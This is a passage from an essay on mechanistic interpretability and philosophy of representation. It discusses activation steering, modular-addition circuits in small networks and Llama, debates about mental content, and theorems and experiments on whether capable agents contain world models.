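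Other work suggests that curved concepts aren't confined to these tasks. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, measured how much the activation spaces of language models bend and found that it varied by concept. Their curved steering method consistently did better than a linear one, especially where the bending was strong. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* acknowledges that linear steering still works when the concept lies on a straight line.

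Curves may also help explain why sparse autoencoders give such variable lists of features. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a set of activations that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder broke this set into pieces with labels such as words beginning with "Hor" and words beginning with "Dor", which give little hint that the set is organized by rhyme.

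To fit their curves, Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the order of the concepts in advance, such as that Tuesday follows Monday. Nobody has such an ordering for more abstract concepts like flattery or persuasion, which they leave to future work. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes part of this difficulty with a method that recovers the curve from the activations without labels.

### States the network would never enter

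In each of these experiments, researchers force a network into a state and observe what follows. Critics object that the network may never enter that state in normal operation, in which case the effects reveal little about how it normally works. Suppose a unit's activation h is always between 0 and 1, and the next layer computes ReLU(h − 2). On ordinary inputs the result is always 0, so the unit has no effect. If a researcher sets h to 5, the result is 3 and the output may change dramatically. The experiment would wrongly suggest that the network uses the unit.

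The straight paths between weekdays show that this happens in real models. Goodfire describes "voids" in activation space, where the car network's predictions become garbled. A straight path can also cross a part of the curve that represents a distant position, which explains why the car jumps. The model's reaction at such points isn't evidence of what it does with ordinary questions.

The emotion experiment is open to this objection because its changes were large. Each added vector was half as long as a typical activation, and the researchers added it in several layers. Adding a vector of that length at right angles to an activation would rotate the activation by about 27 degrees. The best reply is the correlation between natural activations and preferences, which was measured without adding any vectors. An effect that occurs only in abnormal states would be unlikely to follow that correlation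 so closely across 35 vectors.

The swaps of sports and countries used a different safeguard. All the changes were the same size, so size can't explain why swapping one part of a concept succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the other in 5%. But changes of equal size can still produce states that differ in how unusual they are. A state that contains the direction for "Rugby" while everything else still fits soccer may never occur naturally.

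Moving along a fitted curve reduces the problem, and Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that it also helps with the dilemma Sutter and colleagues described. A smooth curve through seven averages is far less able than an unrestricted map to carry out the computation itself. But the curve isn't a perfect guide to the network's normal states, because no question in the weekday task has an answer between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the points between them are interpolations. Copying a complete state from a real run avoids this interpolation, though the copied state is still combined with activations at other positions that came from a different sentence.

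## Whether a mechanism can be explained without saying what its parts represent

Peschl and Riegler's opponents agree that mechanisms matter, but many doubt that anyone can explain a mechanism without saying what its parts represent. This is the first real disagreement between the two sides, and it is hard to settle using a network that nobody understands. Small networks trained on modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock, are a better test because researchers know a great deal about how they work.

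### Adding on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock. Each hour takes up 30° of the dial, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. Adding these angles gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. This is called modular addition, here with a modulus of 12.

A network can store each hour as a point on a circle, using the cosine and sine of its angle as coordinates. It can then find the coordinates of the sum by multiplying and adding:

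cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The point for 5 is (−0.87, 0.5) and the point for 9 is (0, −1). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60°.

To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate *c* a score. For a dial with *p* numbers, the general form is:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each *k* is a frequency, the number of times the sequence of numbers winds around the circle, and αₖ is the weight of that frequency. Every cosine is 1 for the right answer. A single frequency can be enough to identify the right answer, but the neighbouring answers then score almost as high. With p = 12 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. If we add k = 5 with the same weight, the right answer scores 2, its neighbours score 0, and no wrong answer scores more than 1.

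In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of a network that works this way. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

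The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores using only these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing all the other frequencies cut it by 70%. The formula was slightly better at the task than the network it described, so it is an idealisation that leaves out some of what the network does.

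### Clock and pizza

Different mechanisms can produce equally good behaviour. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They concluded that a standard transformer learned the method above, which they called the clock, and that a transformer with its attention held constant learned another, which they called the pizza. Both networks answered every question correctly.

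The pizza method takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles. For 5 and 9, the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), halfway between the rim and the centre at an angle of 210°. All pairs that sum to 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, whereas the clock has to multiply its inputs together. For one frequency, the scores are:

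Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.5 for 5 and 9. It is 0 for two hours on opposite sides of the dial, such as 5 and 11 or 4 and 10. These two pairs have the same midpoint but different right answers, 4 and 2, so a pizza network with a single circle can't distinguish them.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one of the circles in each network. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed completely when *a* and *b* differed by certain amounts. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference between *a* and *b*. A complete pizza network avoids the problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

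McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) question whether these are two different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks one large sum into several small ones. On a 12-hour dial, for example, we can add 5 and 9 by their remainders. Divided by 3, they leave 2 and 0, which sum to 2. Divided by 4, they leave 1 and 1, which also sum to 2. The only hour that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2, so that is the answer. Since 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors like this. The neurons instead respond to groups of numbers that are close together on a given circle, and the right answer is where the groups overlap.

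In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and found that the first-layer neurons of the "clock" network held the same disc of midpoints as those of the "pizza" network. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

Some of this disagreement is about how much detail a mechanism includes. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard graph-search method, which programs can implement with different data structures. The abstract account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, but predicting which sums a stripped-down network will get wrong takes more detail. Both sides agree that these networks store numbers as points on circles, but that didn't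 settle how the networks compute with them.

### How a language model counts months

Language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text, also store numbers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers below 100 in three models. They found that the models' states for numbers lie roughly on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of period 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle of period 2 tracks whether the number is odd. Replacing the state for a number with a point on the fitted helix affected the answer almost as much as restoring the real state did. They argued that the models use the clock method, but couldn't isolate the step that turns the helices for *a* and *b* into the helix for their sum.

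Nikankin and colleagues had proposed a less orderly mechanism, a "bag of heuristics". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes this as many specialised neurons that each respond to a particular arithmetic pattern and together produce the answer. Silencing these neurons badly damages arithmetic but has comparatively little effect on many other abilities.

The findings of *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) partly fit both pictures. The paper studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, even though it stores the months in a ring and might be expected to move six places around it.

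Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from a question about months into an ordinary sum. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the total for the months question, such as 14, or that total plus 100. It never answered with a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced 15 to 3.

Most of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Silencing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The same neurons also handle weekdays and hours. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains how different groups of these neurons compute different parts of the answer. For 6 + 8, one group adds the remainders after division by 2, which are 0 and 0.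 Another adds the remainders after division by 5, which are 1 and 3, and a third computes the last digit, 4.

The evidence has gaps, and Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". To change the model's answers by moving its states around the circles, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. They also studied only one model and didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February.

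The result helps explain the ring of weekdays that Wurgaft and colleagues used to steer the same model at layer 28. At the position where the model gives its answer, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find such a ring before layers 22 to 25, well after the model adds the days in layer 18. This late ring probably represents the answer and plays no part in the addition.

### The same mechanism described twice

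We can now describe a mechanism with and without saying what its states encode. The simplest version of the clock, with 12 hours and one frequency, answers 5 + 9 like this:

| Step | Bare arithmetic | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the inputs | (x₁, y₁) = (−0.87, 0.5) and (x₂, y₂) = (0, −1) | These states encode the angles of 5 and 9 |
| Combine them | u = x₁x₂ − y₁y₂ = 0.5 and v = y₁x₂ + x₁y₂ = 0.87 | This state encodes the angle of the sum |
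| Choose an output | Each output unit has two weights, r and s, and computes ur + vs; the unit with weights (0.5, 0.87) is the most active | The network chooses the hour at that angle |

For this one question, the labels add nothing. The arithmetic alone determines the output exactly and is enough to predict the result of an intervention. If someone set *u* to 0, for example, the most active output unit would be the one with weights (0, 1).

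The labels are more useful for explaining generalisation. Running the bare arithmetic on all 144 questions would show that every answer is right, but not why. The answers are right because the stored numbers are the cosines and sines of evenly spaced angles, and the formulas for adding angles hold for all angles, including those for pairs left out of training.

The reduction is much greater in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which has roughly 226,000 weights but whose scores they describe with only five frequencies and five coefficients. Knowing the frequencies also let them measure how well the network would have done during training with only those five. That measure began to improve before the loss on unseen pairs did, so the general method was already forming while the network still seemed only to have memorised its training data.

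Finding the right description can make a puzzling mechanism simple. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they seemed to do so because researchers had arranged the numbers in the order suited to addition. The order suited to multiplication lists the successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Counting from 0, 6 is in place 3 and 5 is in place 5. These places add up to 8, which wraps around to 2 because there are only six places. The number in place 2 is 2, which is the correct product because 6 × 5 = 30 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. With the numbers in this order, the network's computation can be described with only a few frequencies, and it multiplies by adding places in this way, as if on a clock.

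But a correct label can also suggest an ability the network doesn't have. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. A probe could read the last digits of *a* and *b* from the model's state, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. The paper concludes that training can produce an orderly local arrangement of numbers without a rule for adding beyond the training range. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) similarly finds that language models share a periodic structure for numbers but may differ in what that structure allows them to do. Because of such cases, use-based criteria require that the network use the information as well as contain it.

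The labels vary in how well they predict errors. "This state encodes the angle of *a*" is true of the inputs in both the clock and the pizza, so we can't use it to predict that a pizza network with one circle will fail on opposite hours. We need the arithmetic of midpoints for that. The labels are more helpful in Llama, where two of the 28 neurons indicate whether the total is odd or even. Silencing both makes the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer that is odd when it should be even, or the reverse, as the labels suggest.

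We can also use the labels to locate a mistake. Llama gets some questions wrong, such as "what month is twenty months after October?" When Feucht and colleagues copied its states from questions it got wrong into ordinary sums, it produced the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In many cases the addition had worked and the mistake came later, when the model converted the total into a month. We could reproduce the wrong answer by computing the network's activations without labels, but to call the answer wrong we have to know that the output unit stands for a month and that the right month is June.

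### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks such labels are useful but not part of the mechanism. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she argues that a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a system computes and how computing it helps the system in its normal surroundings. She treats claims about what the system's states represent as a gloss, which scientists add to connect the theory to the ability they want to explain. The same device could compute the same function in different surroundings, where we would describe it as representing something else.

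Llama's addition neurons fit this view well. They add 6 and 8 in the same way whether the 8 comes from "August", "08:00" or the numeral. However, Egan counts the mathematical description as part of the theory. On her view, "150°" belongs in the explanation of the clock and "five o'clock" is a gloss.

Even the numbers that the parts represent are not fixed by the mechanism. Suppose we rename every hour on the dial by multiplying it by 5 and dropping whole turns of 12 hours. Then 5 becomes 1, 9 stays 9 and 2 becomes 10. The network used to compute 5 + 9 = 2, and with the same weights it now computes 1 + 9 = 10, which is also right. On a 12-hour dial, four sets of names work, counting the original, and modulo 113 there are 112. Which set is correct depends only on how we connect the input and output units to the outside world, so the content can change while the mechanism stays the same.

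Nicholas Shea, by contrast, makes content part of the explanation. Suppose someone uses Llama to schedule an appointment six months after August and turns up in the right month. Llama's addition of 6 and 8 only partly explains this success, because the person would have turned up in the wrong month if Llama had treated August as 7 and then added correctly. The explanation also has to mention that the state for 8 corresponded to August. Egan can accept all this, since her theory includes the system's surroundings. She would deny only that the correspondence gives the state a further property of representing August.

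Some philosophers think that scientists who mention content owe an explanation of what content is. Robert Cummins called this an explanatory loan. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks we can understand what talk of representation does for science without first defining content. In his view, it helps scientists project a structure they understand onto one they don't. Someone who found a computer on a beach could read its electrical states as 1s and 0s, then use logic to work out how its parts affect one another. Similarly, researchers studying the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships, understood one of its parts, a pin in a slot, by modelling it on an irregularity in the Moon's motion. This was useful whether or not the pin and slot "really" represent the Moon.

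On Richmond's account, labels do more than make an explanation easier to read, because a projected structure can be wrong. If we had projected a 12-month dial onto Llama's addition neurons, we would have expected totals of 3 and 15 to produce the same state. The experiments showed that they don't. A label can therefore be a hypothesis about causes, even if we can restate the result without the label once it has passed the test.

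In these cases, it seems possible to explain how the mechanism works without saying what its parts stand for in the world, as Beer did for his agents. But the explanation would be of little use without the mathematical reading of the states, and it doesn't by itself show that the behaviour is adequate. Peschl and Riegler are therefore right about part of the explanation, but a smaller part than they claimed.

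Arithmetic is also an easy case for Egan, because what the network does can be described briefly in terms of numbers. Most of what a language model does has no short mathematical description. The Llama neuron that promotes the word "John" also computes a mathematical function, but nobody could state it briefly without mentioning names. In such cases, the gloss may be the only manageable description we have.

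### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for the parts of a mechanism without first deciding what its activations represent. Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues have developed it in several works, including *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* (2025) and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), both published by Goodfire. Where a sparse autoencoder splits up activations, this method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

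W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in its input, vᵢ, and writes to one direction in its output, uᵢ. The parts must add up to the original weights. For any one input, as few parts as possible should matter, and shrinking or removing the rest should not change the network's output. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's loss, this criterion depends on the network's output.

A two-dimensional example shows how this selects the parts. Let W be the matrix that copies its input unchanged. We can split W into one part that copies the first coordinate and one that copies the second, or into two parts that copy the input's components along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). The parts in each pair add up to W. If the network only ever receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first pair is better because each input needs only one of its parts, but would need both diagonal parts. If the inputs were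 always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the diagonal pair would be better for the same reason. The right split therefore depends on which inputs the network receives, but we can find it without saying what those inputs mean.

In principle, we could explain a mechanism without labeling its parts by listing, for each part, the inputs on which it matters and the effect of removing it. That would be possible for a network that adds modulo 113, which has only 12,769 inputs, but not for a language model. For a language model, we need a label such as "this part matters when a total has to be converted to a month", which predicts what the part will do on untested questions and can turn out to be wrong. This label describes an operation instead of a state, which is closer to what Peschl and Riegler wanted, but it still relies on saying that something represents a month.

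### Judging methods by results

Nanda's account of modular addition is still one of the most complete explanations of any trained network, but he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind have turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why, and proposes starting from problems that matter for AI safety, trying the simplest method that might work, and measuring progress by performance on concrete tasks. Earlier that year, the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after finding that they did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

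By this standard, it doesn't matter whether a state really represents "harmful intent" or researchers only interpret it that way, as long as the probe detects harmful requests, including kinds absent from its training data. The standard avoids a dispute that may never be resolved and gives researchers a reason to drop labels that don't help.

However, it depends heavily on the choice of task. Suppose a developer wants to detect when Llama is about to name the wrong month and trains a probe to read the total from layer 18. The probe might do very well at checking whether the model has added correctly, but it would still miss mistakes like the one about October, where the model often has the right total and then converts it into the wrong month.

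## Whether adequate behaviour requires an internal model of the world

If no system can behave adequately without a model of its surroundings, then studying the mechanisms of adequate behaviour, as Peschl and Riegler advise, leads back to the search they rejected. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought no such model was needed. In 1991 he proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent can keep looking at its surroundings instead of storing a description of them.

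### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that some kinds of competence require a world model. They define a world model as a set of probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each giving the chance that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Other researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it also covers learned simulators and models that generate video, and that a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

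The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and probabilities that never change. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must be able to see which state it is in. Given the same goal and history, the agent always takes the same action. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

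From such an agent's choices alone, we can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a door opens 80% of the time when a robot pushes it, and the robot does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent. If the robot can handle goals of depth 101, its choices determine the door's probability of opening to within about 0.06. At depth 10,001, the margin is 0.006. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the margin at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the robot could be competent without knowing anything about such rare events.

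We can recover the probability that the door opens by letting the robot choose between two goals. Both require it to push the door ten times. The first requires the door to open at most *r* times, and the second requires it to open more than *r* times. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen, and a perfect agent chooses the one it is more likely to achieve. When *r* is 7, the second goal has a probability of 0.68, so the robot picks it. When *r* is 8, the first goal has a probability of 0.62, so the robot switches. We can infer from the switch alone that the door opens between about 74% and 84% of the time. More pushes narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

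Richens and colleagues also proved that this cannot work for an agent that optimises only for its next step. A robot that presses whichever of two buttons is more likely to work makes the same choice whether their chances are 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. Its choices show which button is more likely to work, but not how likely either one is to work.

They tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n, the rate the theorem gives for agents that satisfy its assumptions.

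Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, dropped two of the assumptions, that the agent acts deterministically and that it sees the full state of the environment. The result also holds for agents that can achieve far fewer goals. Agents that act partly at random must meet a stricter standard of competence, with δ below ½. In the choice about the door, an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals succeeds half the time whatever the door does, which is always at least 50% of the best possible chance. With δ at ½ or above, that agent would count as competent even though its choices revealed nothing about the door.

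### A model with no particular location

The recovery procedure uses only the agent's policy, the rule that assigns an action to each goal and history, without examining the agent's internals. Very different mechanisms can follow the same policy. An agent could, for example, consist of an enormous table with one row for each combination of goal and history and one action in each row. We could look up the table's actions for goals involving the door and recover the same probability. But no row contains the number 0.8, and no part of the table stores facts about doors. We get the probability by comparing many rows, which the agent itself never does.

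Richens and colleagues point out that the activations must encode the model somehow, since they determine the policy, but this is a very weak sense of "encode". They also say that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. In Yetman's terms, the theorem guarantees that the system carries the information, but not that any state plays a causal role by carrying it.

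Even this weak conclusion is stronger than that of the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is often cited as showing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only, under strong assumptions, that a good controller always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller that takes the same action in every state would meet this condition, and it need not contain any information about its surroundings.

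Peschl and Riegler claim that adequate behaviour doesn't require an accurate map. Whether they are right depends largely on how broad that behaviour has to be. They judge adequacy by functional fitness, and a frog can be fit if it catches enough small dark things. The theorem has no consequences for a creature with so few goals, so their claim is plausible for the frog. But an agent that can pursue almost any goal in its environment, many steps ahead, must have a policy that contains an accurate account of how the environment works, whatever its internal states look like. Their claim is wrong for this agent, at least if "map" includes information spread over the whole policy.

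### The board inside an Othello network

Researchers have to look inside a network to learn whether particular states in it hold a model of the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. It received only lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", with no rules or board, and learned to predict the next move. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, it proposed an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time.

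Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves and retrained the network. It still made almost no illegal moves in such games, so it had not simply memorised games. They also trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when the network had random weights.

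They also changed the internal state so that the probe would report a different colour for one disc. If the network used that state, its predicted moves should then be legal on the altered board. Its predictions averaged 2.68 errors per altered board without the change and 0.12 with it. The intervention worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game, so the network was not retrieving a remembered position.

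The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg soon found that a linear probe works very well if it is trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's, so the label of an unflipped disc switches at every move. Recovering the disc's colour from this label requires an XOR of ownership and whose turn it is, which no linear probe can compute.

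In one respect this supports Peschl and Riegler. The network divides the board by a distinction that suits its own task, and a researcher who looked only for black and white could have concluded that it had no simple code for the board. But "mine" is still a fact about the board, and the internal state tracks it very accurately. The state depends on the system's point of view and also refers to something outside the system.

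In 2024, Adam Karvonen and three co-authors reported in a forum post that many of the Othello network's neurons apply small, local rules to work out the board. One rule might be that if a player has just moved at the end of a row and certain squares in the row are occupied, then a particular disc now belongs to that player. The rules of Othello fit in a paragraph, but the network seems to have learned a large collection of special cases that together give the right board nearly every time. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network contains a single compact algorithm, though they doubted it. The network can therefore represent the present position accurately without having what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model, a general representation of how positions change.

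### Correct directions from an impossible map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network's internal model of its environment is coherent. They noted that getting the next step right is weak evidence of this. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each a thousand squares high, a program that ignores the game and picks a column at random will almost always make a legal move, because the columns take so long to fill.

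Their own tests use sequences instead of single steps. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same junction. If the routes lead to different junctions, it should accept at least one continuation after the first that it rejects after the second. The tester has to choose how low a probability counts as rejection, but doesn't need access to the network's activations.

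Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, the networks produced legal turns almost 100% of the time and usually found valid routes. Probes could identify the current junction from the activations with over 90% accuracy. But the network trained on shortest routes treated two routes to the same junction as equivalent in only about one case in ten. When the researchers reconstructed the map that its directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over other streets.

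Vafa and colleagues tested whether the false streets on the reconstructed map could come from the few mistakes that any network makes. They added random errors to directions from the true map, and the map they reconstructed from those directions was much closer to the real one than the network's map was.

The false map also affected behaviour. Forcing the network to take a detour at 1% of turns reduced the share of journeys it completed from nearly all to about two thirds. A network trained on random walks through the city coped far better with detours and did better on most of the coherence tests. Shortest routes are only a small, orderly part of the possible routes through a city, and a network can do well on them without learning how the streets connect elsewhere.

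This fits the theorem, because the network trained on shortest routes did well on ordinary journeys but failed on the varied tasks that would have required a full model. The high accuracy of the probes is more troubling, because a researcher who relied on them would have concluded that the network tracked its location. In most cases it had a state for the current junction, but it didn't consistently use that state to determine which turns were possible.

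### Predicting orbits without a law of force

Kepler described the paths of the planets long before Newton explained them by a force. In 2025, Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict a planet's future positions very accurately. To test whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions.

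Newton's law makes the gravitational force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula found for the transformer contained one sine function inside another and made no physical sense. The formula also differed for each sample of solar systems, so the network had not learned a single law, even an incorrect one.

A planet on a circular orbit shows why a good predictor may not need the law. If the planet moves through the angle ω between observations, its horizontal position *x* satisfies:

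xₜ₊₁ = 2 cos(ω) xₜ − xₜ₋₁

The same rule holds for its vertical position. We can calculate 2 cos(ω) from three earlier positions, unless the middle one is zero, and then predict the rest of the orbit. The rule doesn't include mass or force. Newton's law also connects different orbits, because it determines how a planet's speed depends on its distance from the sun and on the sun's mass. A network that is given enough of each orbit can predict the rest without using that connection.

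The failure came partly from the network's task and from how it received the data. Ziming Liu and colleagues replied to the study in 2026 by making small changes to the training. The original transformer had treated positions as separate tokens, like words. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions, a transformer learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, much as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole ellipse, and its internal states came to encode the force.

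Their result shows that an ordinary transformer can learn Newton's law, but that it can also predict accurately without learning it. The researchers could choose the restriction that favoured the law because they already knew the law. Someone training a network on a subject whose laws are unknown couldn't choose a restriction this way.

In the same 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on a small number of examples to draw the Othello board. It often put discs in the wrong places, but the wrong board allowed the same next moves as the real one. The network seemed to group boards by the moves they allowed. This doesn't contradict the earlier probes, which were trained on far more examples and only had to find information that was present. A test with few examples shows which distinctions the network relies on most readily when it learns something new.

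The account of understanding in Freeborn's (2026) *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* would in principle allow that the ellipse-fitting transformer understands orbits. A system understands a property of something, in Freeborn's sense, if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to its target and supports reliable prediction. He thinks deep networks often meet this standard but fall short of scientific understanding, partly because their internal terms don't line up with the parts of the thing they model. An ellipse is a real regularity in planetary motion, even if nothing in the network stands for gravity. The taxi network is a harder case for this account, because its predictions were reliable only as long as nobody forced it off its route.

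### Whether different networks converge

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different data and for different tasks come to represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. If each network built its own picture of the world, their representations should differ instead. Huh and colleagues called their proposal the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, an image Peschl and Riegler also used. In their view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of one world, and a network trained on enough of them can recover a model of that world.

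Huh and colleagues tested this with about a thousand pictures and their captions. A vision model converted each picture into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. Much as Laakso and Cottrell had compared distances, Huh and colleagues compared neighbours, listing the ten nearest pictures to each picture and the ten nearest captions to its caption. The score is the average share of items that appear in both lists. For example, if the neighbours of a dog picture include pictures of a wolf and a fox, and the neighbours of its caption include captions for a wolf and a bone, only the wolf counts as shared.

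Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, even though the language models had learned only from text. But the highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were shared. Random lists would score about 0.01, so the overlap is well above chance, but Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement. They also expected limits, since a photograph can't convey everything that a sentence can.

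Some of the best evidence since then comes from text alone. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) learned to translate the vectors of one text model into those of another without any matching pairs of examples. In the best cases, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct ones. This would be impossible if the models arranged texts in completely different ways. But the models had all learned from human writing, so they may share the structure of that writing rather than the structure of the world it describes.

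Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) found a problem with the measures. In a space with many more dimensions than there are examples, random vectors are almost perpendicular and about equally far apart. Two wide networks can therefore have nearly the same pattern of distances even if they have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the examples and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare whole spaces, but the overlap between lists of neighbours remained.

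Measured agreement also depends on the size of the collection. Among a thousand pictures there may be only a few dogs, so two models will agree on a dog's neighbours if they can both recognise dogs. In a collection of millions, the nearest ten will all be dogs, so the models have to agree on breed, posture or background. Sophia Koepke and colleagues (2026) reported that agreement between vision and language models fell considerably when they used collections of that size. The remaining agreement was mostly about broad categories.

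Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, suggests that we should expect different architectures to converge if networks discover real patterns instead of constructing useful ones. Her distinction is helpful, but convergence alone doesn't show that the patterns are real. People choose what to photograph and how to describe it, and two networks could converge on those choices. Two networks trained on the same mistaken encyclopaedia would probably agree on many falsehoods.

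The evidence does count against the strongest reading of Peschl and Riegler, in which the environment only disturbs a system that otherwise follows its own dynamics. Networks with different architectures and different random starting weights end up with overlapping neighbourhoods. Since their dynamics differ, the overlap must come largely from what they were trained on. A constructivist could accept the overlap as a similarity between two constructed worlds, but would still have to explain that similarity.

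### Whether predictive success would be a miracle

Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this argument to neural networks. Like theories, networks condense data and make correct predictions about new cases. This success would be miraculous, they argue, if the networks' internal states didn't correspond, at least roughly, to real things and laws, so we have good reason to think that they do.

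AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, shows why the argument is attractive. In a competition that compared predictions with laboratory results, it placed the protein's backbone to within about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, while the next best entry was off by nearly three. It is hard to believe that it could be this accurate on unfamiliar proteins if nothing inside it corresponded to how the parts of a protein fit together.

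One objection is that success needs no such explanation because developers discard the networks that fail. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made a similar point about scientific theories, of which only the successful survive. But selection explains only why the remaining networks are successful, not why a particular network succeeds. If an exact copy of AlphaFold 2 came into existence by chance, without training or selection, it would predict protein structures just as well, and we would still want to know how.

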